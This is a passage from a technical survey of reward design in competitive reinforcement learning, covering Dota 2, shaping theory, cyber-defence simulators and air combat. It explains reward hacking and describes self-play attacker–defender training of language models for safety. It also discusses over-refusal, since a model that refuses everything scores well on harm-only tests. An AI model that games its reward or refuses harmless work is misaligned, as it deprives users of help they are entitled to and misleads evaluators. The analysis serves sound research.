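| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 |
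| Killing an enemy creep (a computer-controlled soldier) | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Killing a friendly creep, which denies it to the enemy | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Outermost tower, at full health | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Barracks, at full health | 6 | 6 |
| Destroying the ancient and winning | 10 | 10 |

Killing an enemy hero has a reward of −0.6 because the kill also brings gold and experience, which already earn a lot of reward. The penalty reduces the total without making it negative. Berner and colleagues give the same reason for the −0.16 for creeps, which lowers the total for killing one to about 0.4. With the earlier +0.16, the total would have been about 0.72. They don't explain the change of sign, which could be real or a misprint in one of the lists.

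The 2018 version calculated a building's value as its weight × (1 + 2 × the fraction of its health remaining). An outermost tower has a weight of 0.75, so at full health it is worth 0.75 × (1 + 2) = 2.25 to each of the five heroes defending it. If the enemy destroys it, each defender loses 2.25.

The attackers initially earn nothing for this, because the code counts only a team's own buildings. The code then subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. The defenders' average is −2.25, so each attacker receives 0 − (−2.25) = 2.25. The attackers' average is 0 before the subtraction, so the defenders' rewards don't change. The five rewards of 2.25 and five of −2.25 add up to zero.

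For any event, subtracting the enemy team's average reward from the reward of each of a team's five heroes leaves the team with its own total minus the enemy's, and the other team with the negative of that amount. This is a relative reward (λ = 1), with the opponent's success averaged over five heroes.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the subtraction. One was to stop the teams from finding ways for both to gain. Suppose each of the ten heroes collects 100 gold while the teams leave each other alone. Each hero would get a reward of 0.6 without the subtraction but gets 0 with it, so a truce gains them nothing. In the Agar.io experiments, the agents were meant to discover cooperation, but here cooperation would have kept OpenAI's agents from learning to fight.

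The other reason was to reward attack and defence together. Giving a tower a value gives one team a reason to protect it and the other an equal reason to destroy it, so the designer doesn't have to balance two lists of rewards.

Subtracting the enemy team's rewards keeps the game zero-sum, but if the reward values are poorly chosen, the teams could still be competing for gold instead of victory. A team whose heroes each collect 1,000 more gold than the enemy's gains 6 points per hero, which is more than the separate bonus of 5 for winning in the 2019 version. OpenAI reduced this risk by shrinking every reward except the win bonus as the game went on. After 30 minutes, the other rewards counted for 0.6³, or about 22%, of their original value. OpenAI's stated purpose was to keep the late game from dominating what the agents learned, since heroes are more powerful then and collect far more reward.

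OpenAI also had to divide rewards within a team. If each hero kept only its own reward, it would have little reason to help the others. If the heroes shared everything from the start, a beginner would often receive reward for something a teammate had done. A setting called team spirit, written τ (tau), controls the balance:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

Suppose one hero earns 0.4 for killing a creep and its four teammates earn nothing, so the team's average is 0.08. At τ = 0.2, the hero receives 0.336 and each teammate 0.016. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.08. The team's total is 0.4 in both cases, so the game remains zero-sum. In the 2018 experiment, OpenAI raised τ from 0.2 to 0.97 during training, so the heroes first learned from their own actions and later from the team's results.

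OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although its human opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Berner and colleagues say they chose what to reward at the start, using team members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. The whole system produced strong players, but these results don't show how much the subtraction contributed. Subtraction prevents both teams from gaining together, but the designer must still decide what a tower or a unit of gold is worth.

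### Paying for progress and taking it back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards that makes those values much less critical. The designer gives every state of the game a score, called its potential and written Φ (phi). A state closer to victory might get a higher potential. Whenever the agent moves from one state to the next, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

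bonus = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose an episode passes through four states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃. Each later bonus is discounted by one more factor of γ:

| Step | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ₁ − Φ₀ | γΦ₁ − Φ₀ |
| 2 | γΦ₂ − Φ₁ | γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁ |
| 3 | γΦ₃ − Φ₂ | γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂ |

In the last column, γΦ₁ and γ²Φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀. On a longer path, the terms for all the states between the first and last cancel in the same way.

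If the designer sets the potential to 0 in every final state, the bonuses for an episode add up to −Φ₀. The agent can't influence this number, because it depends only on where the episode began. Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same amount, so the same policy remains best. The bonuses still help during training, because the agent finds out immediately whether a move led to a better state.

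In the StarCraft example, this stops the agent from farming the enemy's shields. If the potential is the damage an enemy has taken and not yet recovered, it is 0 when the shields are full and 50 when they are down. Without discounting, the agent earns +50 for shooting the shields down and −50 when they regrow, so a full cycle earns 0.

With discounting, a plain +50 and −50 would leave a small net gain. At γ = 0.99, if the shields regrow all at once ten steps later, the loss counts as only 45.2, so each cycle earns 4.8. The formula with γ removes this gain. The first hit earns 0.99 × 50 − 0 = 49.5. The agents then lose 0.5 at each of the next nine steps, while the shields stay down, for a total of 4.3 after discounting. The regrowth subtracts another 45.2, and 49.5 − 4.3 − 45.2 = 0.

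The same rule makes every reward for damage temporary. When the battle ends, the potential returns to 0 and the agents give back whatever they have accumulated, whether they win or lose. If the true reward for winning is 200, delaying the win by ten steps reduces its value to about 181, and collecting more damage rewards in the meantime does not make up for the loss.

Designers can also put a penalty for the opponent's success into the potential, for example by setting the potential to the agent's own health minus λ times the enemy's health. Because the bonuses cancel, λ can affect how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best. If the penalty is in the terminal reward instead, λ can change the best policy.

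Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that didn't have this form. They also proved, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that any change other than adding a bonus of this form or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a change can still be harmless in a particular game.

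OpenAI's Dota 2 reward is a partial example. A hero loses reward when it takes damage and regains the same amount when it heals. Because each team's reward is subtracted from the other's, the enemy gains reward when the hero is hurt and loses it again when the hero heals, so wounding a hero repeatedly is not an easy source of reward. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they say that its guarantees don't apply. Under some of their rules, gains and losses don't fully cancel. A hero keeps the reward for gold even if it later loses the gold, and because rewards shrink during the game, an injury counts for slightly more than the healing that follows.

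#### When several agents are learning

With several learning agents, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so no single policy is best. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs fixed. Shaping shifts the value of each of that agent's possible policies by the same −Φ₀, so their ranking doesn't change. This holds whether one agent receives the bonuses or all of them do.

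The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko also showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting an agent with different estimates of how good each state is. Those estimates influence what the agent tries first, which changes what the other agents experience and learn.

They demonstrated this in a small game for two agents. The first agent can choose a safe route that earns 9. Otherwise both agents move to a risky state, where they earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so are the two ways of matching. The researchers trained pairs of agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times:

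| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | To match, 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | To take the safe route, and never to match |
| Bonus for mismatching that isn't potential-based | To mismatch |

The badly chosen potential gave the highest score to the state in which the agents had picked different actions. This drove them away from the risky state, though they didn't learn to mismatch, because mismatching still wasn't an equilibrium. They settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, whereas agents without shaping took 29,000 to settle on anything, so faster learning didn't indicate a better result.

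In the last experiment, the agents received new rewards of 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for mismatching. Mismatching then earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while matching earned 10 + 10 = 20, so the agents learned to mismatch.

A bad potential left these agents only one point worse off, with 9 instead of 10, but the gap between equilibria could be much larger in another game. This problem largely disappears in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's average reward is the same in every equilibrium. Subtraction and potential-based shaping therefore work well together. Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach an equilibrium.

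The proof also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Designers may want to adjust it as they learn more about the game, a case Devlin and Kudenko later addressed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The derivation above suggests that the terms still cancel if the code uses the same number for a state when the agent leaves it as it did when the agent arrived.

### Fading the guidance out

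A designer can also add rewards in any form and remove them once the agent no longer needs them. Bansal and colleagues did this in four games with simulated bodies, including a sumo match and a penalty shoot-out. A win was worth +1000 and a loss −1000. Early in training, the agents also received a reward at every step for basic skills such as standing and moving towards a goal. A number α (alpha) controlled the mixture:

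reward at each step = α × guidance + (1 − α) × result

The reward for the result was 0 until the last step of a match. At the start of training, α was 1 and the agents learned only from the guidance. α then fell steadily to 0, over 500 rounds of training in most of the games. The guidance typically lasted for 10–15% of training, and after that only the result counted.

The researchers compared these agents with others that received both the step-by-step rewards and the reward for the result throughout training. The agents whose step-by-step rewards faded won clearly more often in both sumo and the shoot-out. The others had learned to collect the step-by-step rewards. In sumo, they stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring. In the shoot-out, the defender concentrated on standing, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which made the ball easy to stop.

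The size of the rewards helps explain this. A humanoid earned 5 for each step it stayed upright, before some deductions. At the discount factor of 0.995 that Bansal and colleagues used, standing for 200 steps is worth about 633, while a win at that point is worth about 367. An agent could therefore get most of its reward without learning to wrestle.

Keeping the step-by-step rewards throughout training was harmful here, but leaving them out from the start would have been worse. Bansal and colleagues found them crucial early on, because without them the agents couldn't find a way to win. The rewards had no term for many of the more complex skills the agents learned later, such as ducking and fooling an opponent.

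Once the step-by-step rewards have faded out, only the reward the designer chose for the result remains. The agents may still not find the best policy for that reward, because their early habits can affect what they try later, much as a bad potential did in the matching game. The designer also has to choose when to end the guidance. If it ends too early, the agents may not have learned to stand, and if it ends too late, they spend most of their training on something other than winning.

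In sumo, a win earned 1000 and a loss earned −1000, but both wrestlers also received −1000 for a draw, so the game wasn't zero-sum. Because a draw was no better than a loss, an agent should take any risk that raises its chance of winning, as it would at λ = 0, despite the penalty for losing. Penalizing draws this way also removes the incentive that may have kept the Pommerman agents in hiding, since a draw in Pommerman was worth more than a defeat.

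### Learning the weights

Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used the training process to set the step-by-step rewards. Their agents played capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. The game awards points for events such as capturing a flag, and each agent had its own weights for turning those points into rewards.

Each of 30 agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its own weighted rewards. A slower process, running alongside, compared how often the agents' teams won, replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, and made small random changes to the copies' reward weights. An agent whose weights led it to collect points without winning was therefore likely to be replaced.

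The slower process could learn from wins and losses alone because its task was much simpler. An agent has to choose thousands of actions in a match, while the slower process chooses only a small set of weights and other training settings and can test them over many matches.

The finished agents beat strong human players. A team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and won only 25% of their games. Agents trained by self-play with hand-tuned rewards never reached the level of strong human players. But the full agent also had a different kind of memory and trained with a varied population, so its advantage can't be attributed to the learned weights alone.

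This method tests rewards by the wins they produce, so the designer no longer has to guess what a flag or a tag is worth. It has no proof like the one for potentials. A set of weights is kept if it works against the other agents in the population, but it might work badly against a different opponent. The designer still chooses which events can earn a reward and what counts as a win.

Language models can now write the reward. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write rewards for attackers trained to make a fixed victim fail. GPT-4o wrote four candidate rewards as code from a description of the task, and the researchers trained an attacker briefly with each. GPT-4o then read the training statistics, picked the most effective reward and wrote four new candidates based on it. The process needed four rounds.

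They compared the resulting attackers with two earlier methods, one that rewarded only wins and losses and one that also minimised the victim's reward. The tasks were three of the games that Bansal and colleagues had designed and three driving simulations. These are the attackers' success rates:

| Task | Win or loss only | Victim's reward also minimised | Reward written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
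| Sumo | 37% | 51% | 60% |
| Blocking a runner | 51% | 74% | 80% |
| Penalty shoot-out | 68% | 80% | 87% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% |
| Cutting in from a slip road | 27% | 33% | 51% |

The middle column is the closest to a penalty on the opponent's success, and it beats the first column in every task. But the columns compare whole training methods, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-4o's rewards helped most in the driving tasks, where they added 10 to 18 percentage points to the middle column's results, compared with 6 to 9 in the other three tasks.

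The reward that GPT-4o wrote for sumo has one score for standing steadily and another for unbalancing the opponent and controlling the ring. As the attacker's win rate rises, the weight shifts from standing to fighting, which resembles the fading guidance that Bansal and colleagues designed by hand. The reward also includes a bonus for the result and penalties for energy use and long matches.

The attacker could farm such a reward, because it gets the reward for unbalancing the opponent whether or not it goes on to win. The selection process provides some protection, since a reward that produced few successes would probably lose to another candidate. But the process can't detect a success obtained in the wrong way, so the NetHack agent that mistook a hallucinated monster for the Oracle would have scored well. And because the researchers chose each reward for its effect on one fixed victim,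 it may not work against an opponent that is still learning.

### When winning isn't the whole aim

Sometimes designers add a permanent bonus because they want something besides a win. In the penalty shoot-out, Bansal and colleagues gave a successful defender an extra reward of 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end. They kept these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

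The bonuses change which defender is best. Suppose one defender saves 60% of shots without touching the ball, perhaps by putting the kicker off, and ends up on the ground. It averages 0.6 × 1000 − 0.4 × 1000 = 200. Another touches the ball and stays upright on every save, so each save earns 2000, and it needs to save only 40% of shots to get the same average. Someone who wants to win shoot-outs should prefer the first defender, but someone making an animation might reasonably prefer the second.

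The same researchers' blocking game has a similar rule. A blocker that stops the runner gets a reward of 1000 if it is standing at the end and 0 if it has fallen. Under this rule, the attacker in *Adversarial Policies* that won by lying on the ground would have earned nothing for its wins.

*Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) describes a simulated boat that defends a flag by tagging an attacker that tries to steal it. To encourage the boat to save energy, a bonus gives it 0.5 for every step it stays still and subtracts 0.5 when it changes speed or direction. The paper cites the potential-based formula, but the bonus as described doesn't follow it, because these rewards never cancel.

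Against the harder of two attackers, the defender scored about 50–60% lower with the energy bonus than with the other rewards tested. It learned to wait beside its flag, let the attacker take it, and tag the attacker on the way out. The defender loses 1 point when the attacker takes the flag and gains 1 for the late tag, for a total of 0. Tagging the attacker before it reached the flag would have earned 2.

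Kliem and Dasgupta conclude that the bonus saved energy without significantly harming performance, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of half the score. The policy might still suit a real boat with a small battery. They also found that with a different setting, the defender moved more and scored higher but used more energy. The choice between these settings depends on how many points a unit of energy is worth to the owner, which no shaping theorem can determine.

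A designer who rewards only the result faces the same decision. In the duel at the start, a close fight scored higher under the relative reward than staying out of range, even though A was usually shot in the close fight. Potential-based shaping would preserve that ranking exactly. Fading guidance would end with the same reward, and a search for weights that maximised that reward would favour agents that fought at close range. To keep A unharmed, the designer would have to change how the duel is scored, for example by raising λ in the terminal reward.

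## What does a defender learn when it is paid for the attacker's failure?

A program that defends a computer network has the same goal as the duellist whose designer only wanted it unharmed, which is to prevent harm. When it works perfectly, intruders achieve nothing and everyone else keeps working. This gives the designer very little to reward, so most rewards for defenders consist of penalties for what the attacker achieves.

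If those penalties are the whole reward, the defender has an easy way to get a perfect score. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) points out that a defender with no other goal could immediately shut off access to the entire system. The attacker would have nothing left to do, but ordinary users couldn't get in either. A heavy penalty produced the same kind of withdrawal in the duel, except that here other people bear the cost. The paper therefore charges the defender for its own actions too:

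reward = −(defensive steps × cost per step) − (targets lost × cost per target)

The cost per step stands in for the defender's own success, a network that people can use. If saving one target takes eight steps, the defender should take them only if losing the target costs more than eight steps do. The ratio between the two costs plays the same role as the penalty weight, λ.

### The CAGE challenges

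Researchers often test such defenders in the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, a series of public competitions run by an international defence research group. DST Group, Australia's defence science organisation, dates the first to August 2021. The challenges use a simulator called CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym). According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two involve defending a small company network, and the third involves defending a network of drones.

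The second challenge, CAGE 2, has 13 machines in three groups. The attacker starts on an employee's computer, has to pass through the company's servers, and tries to disrupt an operational server that a factory depends on. Each turn, the defender can, for example, look for intruders, set up a decoy, or restore a machine to its original state. It faces one of two scripted attackers. B-line knows the layout and heads almost straight for the operational server, while Meander explores each group of machines before moving on.

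The attacker also keeps a foothold on one user machine that the defender can't restore. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says this rule is meant to prevent trivial defences. Without it, a defender might remove the attacker on the first turn and have nothing more to learn.

*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the penalties. The last column shows how long a restored machine must stay clean to repay the cost of restoring it, counting only the penalty for that machine:

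| Event | Penalty | Clean turns needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls a user machine | 0.1 per turn | 10 |
| Attacker controls a server | 1 per turn | 1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 per turn | Less than 1 |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 each time | |

The charge for restoring represents the disruption to people who were using the machine.

### When is restoring a machine worth it?

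The last column is misleading, because an attacker uses one machine to reach the next. In a 30-turn example with the published penalties and invented timings, the attacker controls a user machine from turn 6, a company server from turn 11 and the operational server from turn 16. It disrupts the operational server on every turn from turn 17. If the defender restores a machine one turn after losing it, the machine stays clean for three turns before the attacker retakes it. The attacker then has to start again from that machine.

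| Defence | Penalties for controlled machines | Penalties for disruption | Cost of restoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 37.5 | 140 | 0 | 177.5 |
| Restore the user machine once | 29.2 | 100 | 1 | 130.2 |
| Restore the company server every time | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Restore the user machine every time | 0.7 | 0 | 6 | 6.7 |

Restoring the user machine once incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids only 0.3 in penalties on that machine. But it also delays the rest of the attack by four turns, which avoids another 48. Restoring the machine every time gives the lowest total penalty of the four defences, even though no single restore avoids as much on the user machine as it incurs. If the attacker could retake the machine after only one clean turn, this defence would incur a total penalty of 13.3, and protecting the server would incur slightly less.

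An agent trained on these penalties therefore has to connect a penalty it takes now with a disaster it prevents many turns later. Restoring often is not enough. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) gives the organisers' results for two sample defenders over 100 turns against B-line: a learned defender scored −30, and a hand-written one based on restoring scored −184. A defender takes one action per turn, so restoring can account for at most 100 of the points the second one lost, and at least 84 must have come from what the attacker did.

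### Changing the size of the penalties

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, tested how much the numbers matter. They took the winning design from CAGE 2, trained it 15 times with each set of penalties, and scored every version by the original penalties:

| Penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10 become | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
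|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1 and 10 (unchanged) | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| 1, 10 and 100 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.7 | −42.2 |

The scores are averages over 100 turns. None of the changes made a significant difference against B-line, but two made the defender much worse against Meander.

The experiment shows that the results can be very sensitive to the penalties, but not that the ratio between them was responsible. In the last row, losing a user machine counts for a tenth as much relative to everything else, so the poor result could be an effect of λ. But the result in the second row was just as bad, and that row only divides every penalty by ten, which can't change which policy is best. Training must have gone wrong there, and the same thing may have happened in the last row.

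Bates and colleagues also gave the defender a small bonus, 0.1 or 1, for every turn on which it would otherwise have received 0, but found no significant improvement. There was some risk that the defender would learn to earn the bonus by not looking for intruders, but it didn't.

Faults in the simulator make studies harder to compare. The organisers fixed two bugs after the competition, and when Bates and colleagues retrained the winning design, its score against B-line went from −13.8 to −16.0. *CybORG++* (2024) reports another fault, that only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty.

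### Rewarding only a clean network

The CAGE penalties are a dense reward, which scores many events along the way, while a sparse reward scores only one or two. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, compared the two in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator. They arranged between 2 and 50 machines in a line, with an attacker that entered at a fixed point and attacked on 90% of turns, and whose attacks never failed. They trained 25 agents for each setting and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes.

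One sparse reward gave the defender +1 for each turn on which no machine was compromised. The other gave −1 for each turn on which every machine was. The dense reward subtracted 1 for each compromised machine. To compare the agents fairly, the researchers counted compromised machines after each player's move, since a defender that moves second can clean up before the turn ends. These are the average numbers of compromised machines in the 50-machine network:

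| Setting | Reward for a clean network | Penalty for losing every machine | Penalty for each machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker moves first | 0.90 | 19.72 | 7.68 |
| Defender moves first | 12.68 | 26.48 | 8.30 |
| Defender moves first and can use decoys | 1.36 | 24.33 | 8.42 |

Rewarding a clean network worked best in two of the three settings, and 0.90 is the best possible result in the first. It did worse than the dense reward in the second setting, where the attacker moves last and the defender can't stop it in advance. There, the network ends a turn clean only if the attacker does nothing, which happens one turn in ten, so the agent has few rewards to learn from.

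The penalty for losing every machine fails for a related reason. As the defender improves, it incurs this penalty less often and so has less to learn from.

A reward of +1 for a clean network and a penalty of −1 for an unclean one are equivalent, because subtracting 1 from the first scheme gives the second. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) made this change in a ten-machine network, and all 25 agents still reached the best possible score when the attacker moved first. The result depended on which event the reward counted, not on whether the designer described it as the defender's success or the attacker's failure.

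None of these sparse rewards penalizes restoring. When the attacker moved first, the agents trained for a clean network restored a machine on all 100 turns. Agents trained with a dense reward that subtracted 0.5 per restore did so on about 81 turns. The first group was perfect by the researchers' measure, which counts only compromised machines and ignores the disruption that wiping computers so often might cause in an office.

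When the defender moved first and had decoys, the pattern reversed. The agents trained for a clean network restored less than once per episode and spent nearly all their other turns placing decoys, while the agents penalized for restoring still did it 41 times. The clean-network agents had no reason to avoid disrupting users in either setting, so they used whichever action kept the attacker out.

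#### The same comparison in CAGE 2

The 2026 paper also used a corrected version of CAGE 2 with the B-line attacker. Here the positive sparse reward gave +1 when the attacker held no machines beyond its foothold among the user machines, and the negative one gave −1 when the attacker disrupted the operational server. The first three rows are averages per 100-turn episode:

| | Default CAGE penalties | Reward for containing the attacker | Penalty for disruption only |
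|---|---|---|---|
| Machines restored | 85.6 | 66.3 | 28.6 |
| User machines restored | 16.3 | 62.9 | 6.7 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 | 4.93 |
| Compromised machines, average | 1.41 | 1.29 | 2.77 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% of results | 2.02 | 3.11 | 3.64 |

The agents penalised only for disruption allowed by far the most disruption. Penalising only the event the designer fears can be a poor way to teach an agent to prevent it, because the agent is not rewarded for stopping the attacker earlier.

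The agents trained with the default penalties used about two-thirds of their restores on the company's servers and just under a fifth on user machines, which is closer to the third defence in the worked episode than to the fourth. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for restoring, which equals the penalty for losing a user machine for ten turns. That may be right, but in the worked episode the same penalties favoured restoring the user machine. The agents may simply have failed to discover that restoring it reduces later penalties, because the reduction comes so long after the penalty for restoring.

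The paper recommends sparse rewards by default and describes the resulting policies as lower-risk. The CAGE results support only part of this. Agents rewarded for containment restored fewer machines, even though restoring was not penalized, and they usually kept the attacker among the least important machines. But they allowed about nine times as many disruptions as the default agents, and their worst results were worse. Scored by the default penalties, they lost an average of 1.37 points per turn, compared with 0.99 for the default agents, although their median was slightly better. A factory owner might reasonably accept more intrusions on office computers in return for fewer stoppages.

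### What practitioners advise

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports advice on building training environments from 25 specialists from universities, companies and government, who met online in November 2025. They recommend that designers explain how each part of a reward serves the purpose of the defence, because every number in the reward sets how much one kind of harm counts relative to another. They also recommend keeping rewards simple, and preferably sparse, as long as the agent can reach the rewarded states during training.

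The specialists' advice that applies most directly to over-blocking is to simulate ordinary users realistically. Without such users, a defender can learn to keep attackers out while severely disrupting normal traffic, and the simulation won't reveal the damage. The specialists also warn against judging a defender by its total reward, which measures only how well it has learned to collect that reward. They recommend checking which machines the attacker reached and where the defender intervened.

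Hicks and Bates also ran the experiments on sparse rewards, so their advice to prefer sparse rewards doesn't independently confirm the results. That advice is also in tension with the advice about users. A designer who wants to follow both could reward the defender only on turns when the network is clean and the users can work, but that makes the reward harder to reach.

The fourth CAGE challenge, which DST Group announced in February 2024, includes simulated users. A team of defenders protects a larger network. The team's task, as described in the instructions, *cage challenge 4*, is to keep public services available and protect day-to-day operations where possible. The reward subtracts points for work the users lose, services they can't reach and damage the attacker does.

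It also subtracts a point each time a defender orders a machine to be restored, a penalty that isn't in the instructions' reward tables. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, through the same 100 episodes. KEEP lost 187 points on average and H-MARL lost 136. Restore penalties made up about 41% of KEEP's loss and 40 of the 51 points between the two, so most of the gap reflects how often each defender restored machines.

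The simulator even subtracts a point for restores that never happen. Restoring takes five turns, and if a defender receives another order in the meantime, the simulator ignores the order but still subtracts the point. H-MARL normally checks whether it is busy before giving an order. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, its score fell by 146 points even though it carried out the same actions.

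In another test, a hand-written supervisor could see which machines the attacker held and order the defenders to restore them. Excluding the penalties for orders, the supervisor improved KEEP's score by 24.0 points and H-MARL's by 21.7. But the extra orders, including those the simulator ignored, added penalties of 36.9 and 46.0 points, so both totals fell, although KEEP's drop was within the range of chance. If the penalty had been 0.4 points per order instead of 1, the same behaviour would have raised both totals. Whether the supervisor appears to help therefore depends on the size of a penalty that many readers of the scores may not know exists.

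### Training a language model against an attacker

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model to resist harmful requests. In attacker–defender training, one model writes requests and another answers them. The attacker earns a reward when the answer is harmful, and the defender earns one when it isn't.

The developer wants only the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes the attacker as an auxiliary part of the method, meant to help the defender improve. This attacker also learns, unlike the scripted attackers in CAGE 2, so it can look for a new weakness once the defender has fixed an old one.

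The attacker and defender share the same network parameters in this method. As an odd side effect, the attacker began refusing to rewrite requests after about 200 training steps in some runs with Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. The paper suggests that the model's existing safety training had carried over to the attacker's role. It reports that the defender improved consistently on safety tests despite the occasional refusals.

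Refusing everything is the defender's equivalent of shutting down the network. A plain refusal is almost never harmful, so a model that refuses every request gets a nearly perfect score on any test that counts only harmful answers. If every request in training comes from an attacker trying to cause harm, training doesn't penalize refusing everything either. The result is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. To interpret an improvement on a safety test, readers therefore also need to see how the model answers harmless requests.

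The usual remedy is to include harmless requests in the training and reward the defender for answering them helpfully. If the training contains equal numbers of harmless requests and attacks, the reward is:

reward = share of harmless requests answered helpfully − λ × share of attacks answered harmfully

Here are four ways a model might behave, with invented rates:

| Policy | Helpful answers | Harmful answers | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
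|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse anything suspicious | 70% | 2% | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Judge each request carefully | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.45 | −1.55 |
| Answer everything | 100% | 60% | 0.40 | −5.00 | −29.00 |

Without the reward for helpfulness, refusing everything is best at every positive λ. With it, the best policy is to answer everything when λ is below about 0.09, judge carefully between 0.09 and about 8, refuse anything suspicious between 8 and 35, and refuse everything above 35. A developer who cares a great deal about harm may reasonably choose to refuse anything suspicious, which gives harmful answers less than half as often as careful judgement but refuses 30% of harmless requests instead of 5%.

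The mix of requests also changes the weight. If the training contains nine attacks for every harmless request, harmful answers count nine times as much relative to helpful ones, so λ = 1 has the same effect as λ = 9 in the table. At that weight, the best policy is to refuse anything suspicious. A developer could therefore make a model refuse more often by adding attacks to its training, without changing the reward formula.

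### Charging for an action or for its effect

CAGE 2 and the language-model reward represent the defender's own success in different ways. CAGE 2 subtracts 1 from the defender's reward each time it restores a machine, regardless of how many people were using the machine or whether the attacker was on it. The language-model reward for helpful answers depends on what the user received.

The equivalent of the CAGE charge would be to subtract a fixed amount for every refusal. This would discourage a model from refusing harmless requests, but also from refusing attacks, and a large enough charge would make it answer both. The reward for helpfulness avoids this problem, but it needs a reliable way to tell which requests are harmless. If a judge mistakes an attack for a harmless request, the defender is rewarded for the harmful answer.

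CAGE 4 uses both approaches, since it penalizes the defender for the work users lose and for ordering a restore. If people can't work while a machine is being restored, the defender is penalized twice for the same disruption. Removing the fixed penalty for ordering a restore would avoid this, but the simulated users would then have to be realistic enough to show how much a restore disrupts their work.

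Either kind of counter-term gives a learning attacker another way to score. In the worked episode, the defender that restored the user machine every time lost 6.7 points, 6 of them for its own restores. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could earn most of its reward by provoking disruptive restores, without ever reaching a server. The scripted attackers in CAGE 2 don't learn to do this. In language-model training, the same incentive would lead an attacker to write harmless requests that look dangerous, which could be useful because the defender would get practice at answering them.

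## What do air combat simulators reward?

A simulated fighter aircraft attacks and defends at the same time, so its reward usually combines bonuses for shooting down the enemy with penalties for being hit. The aircraft may fly for minutes before either happens, so designers also reward it for getting into a good position. This positional reward often weights the enemy's success differently from the other terms, so a single reward function has several penalty weights.

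### The usual parts

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* and Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DRG-MAPPO*, both train teams of two aircraft that fight with missiles from beyond visual range. *Light Aircraft Game* covers closer fights. Between them, they contain most of the usual parts. In this table, the result, position and missile terms come from the cooperative air combat paper, the events and altitude terms from *Light Aircraft Game*, and the area term from *DRG-MAPPO*:

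| Part | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Final result | +1000 for a win, −1000 for a defeat, 0 for a draw |
| Events | +200 for shooting down an enemy, −200 for being shot down or crashing |
| Position | Up to 1 per step for pointing at a nearby enemy |
| Incoming missile | Down to −1 per step as the missile gets closer |
| Altitude | Down to −1 for flying too low, and again for flying too slowly at low altitude |
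| Area | A fixed penalty for leaving the combat zone |

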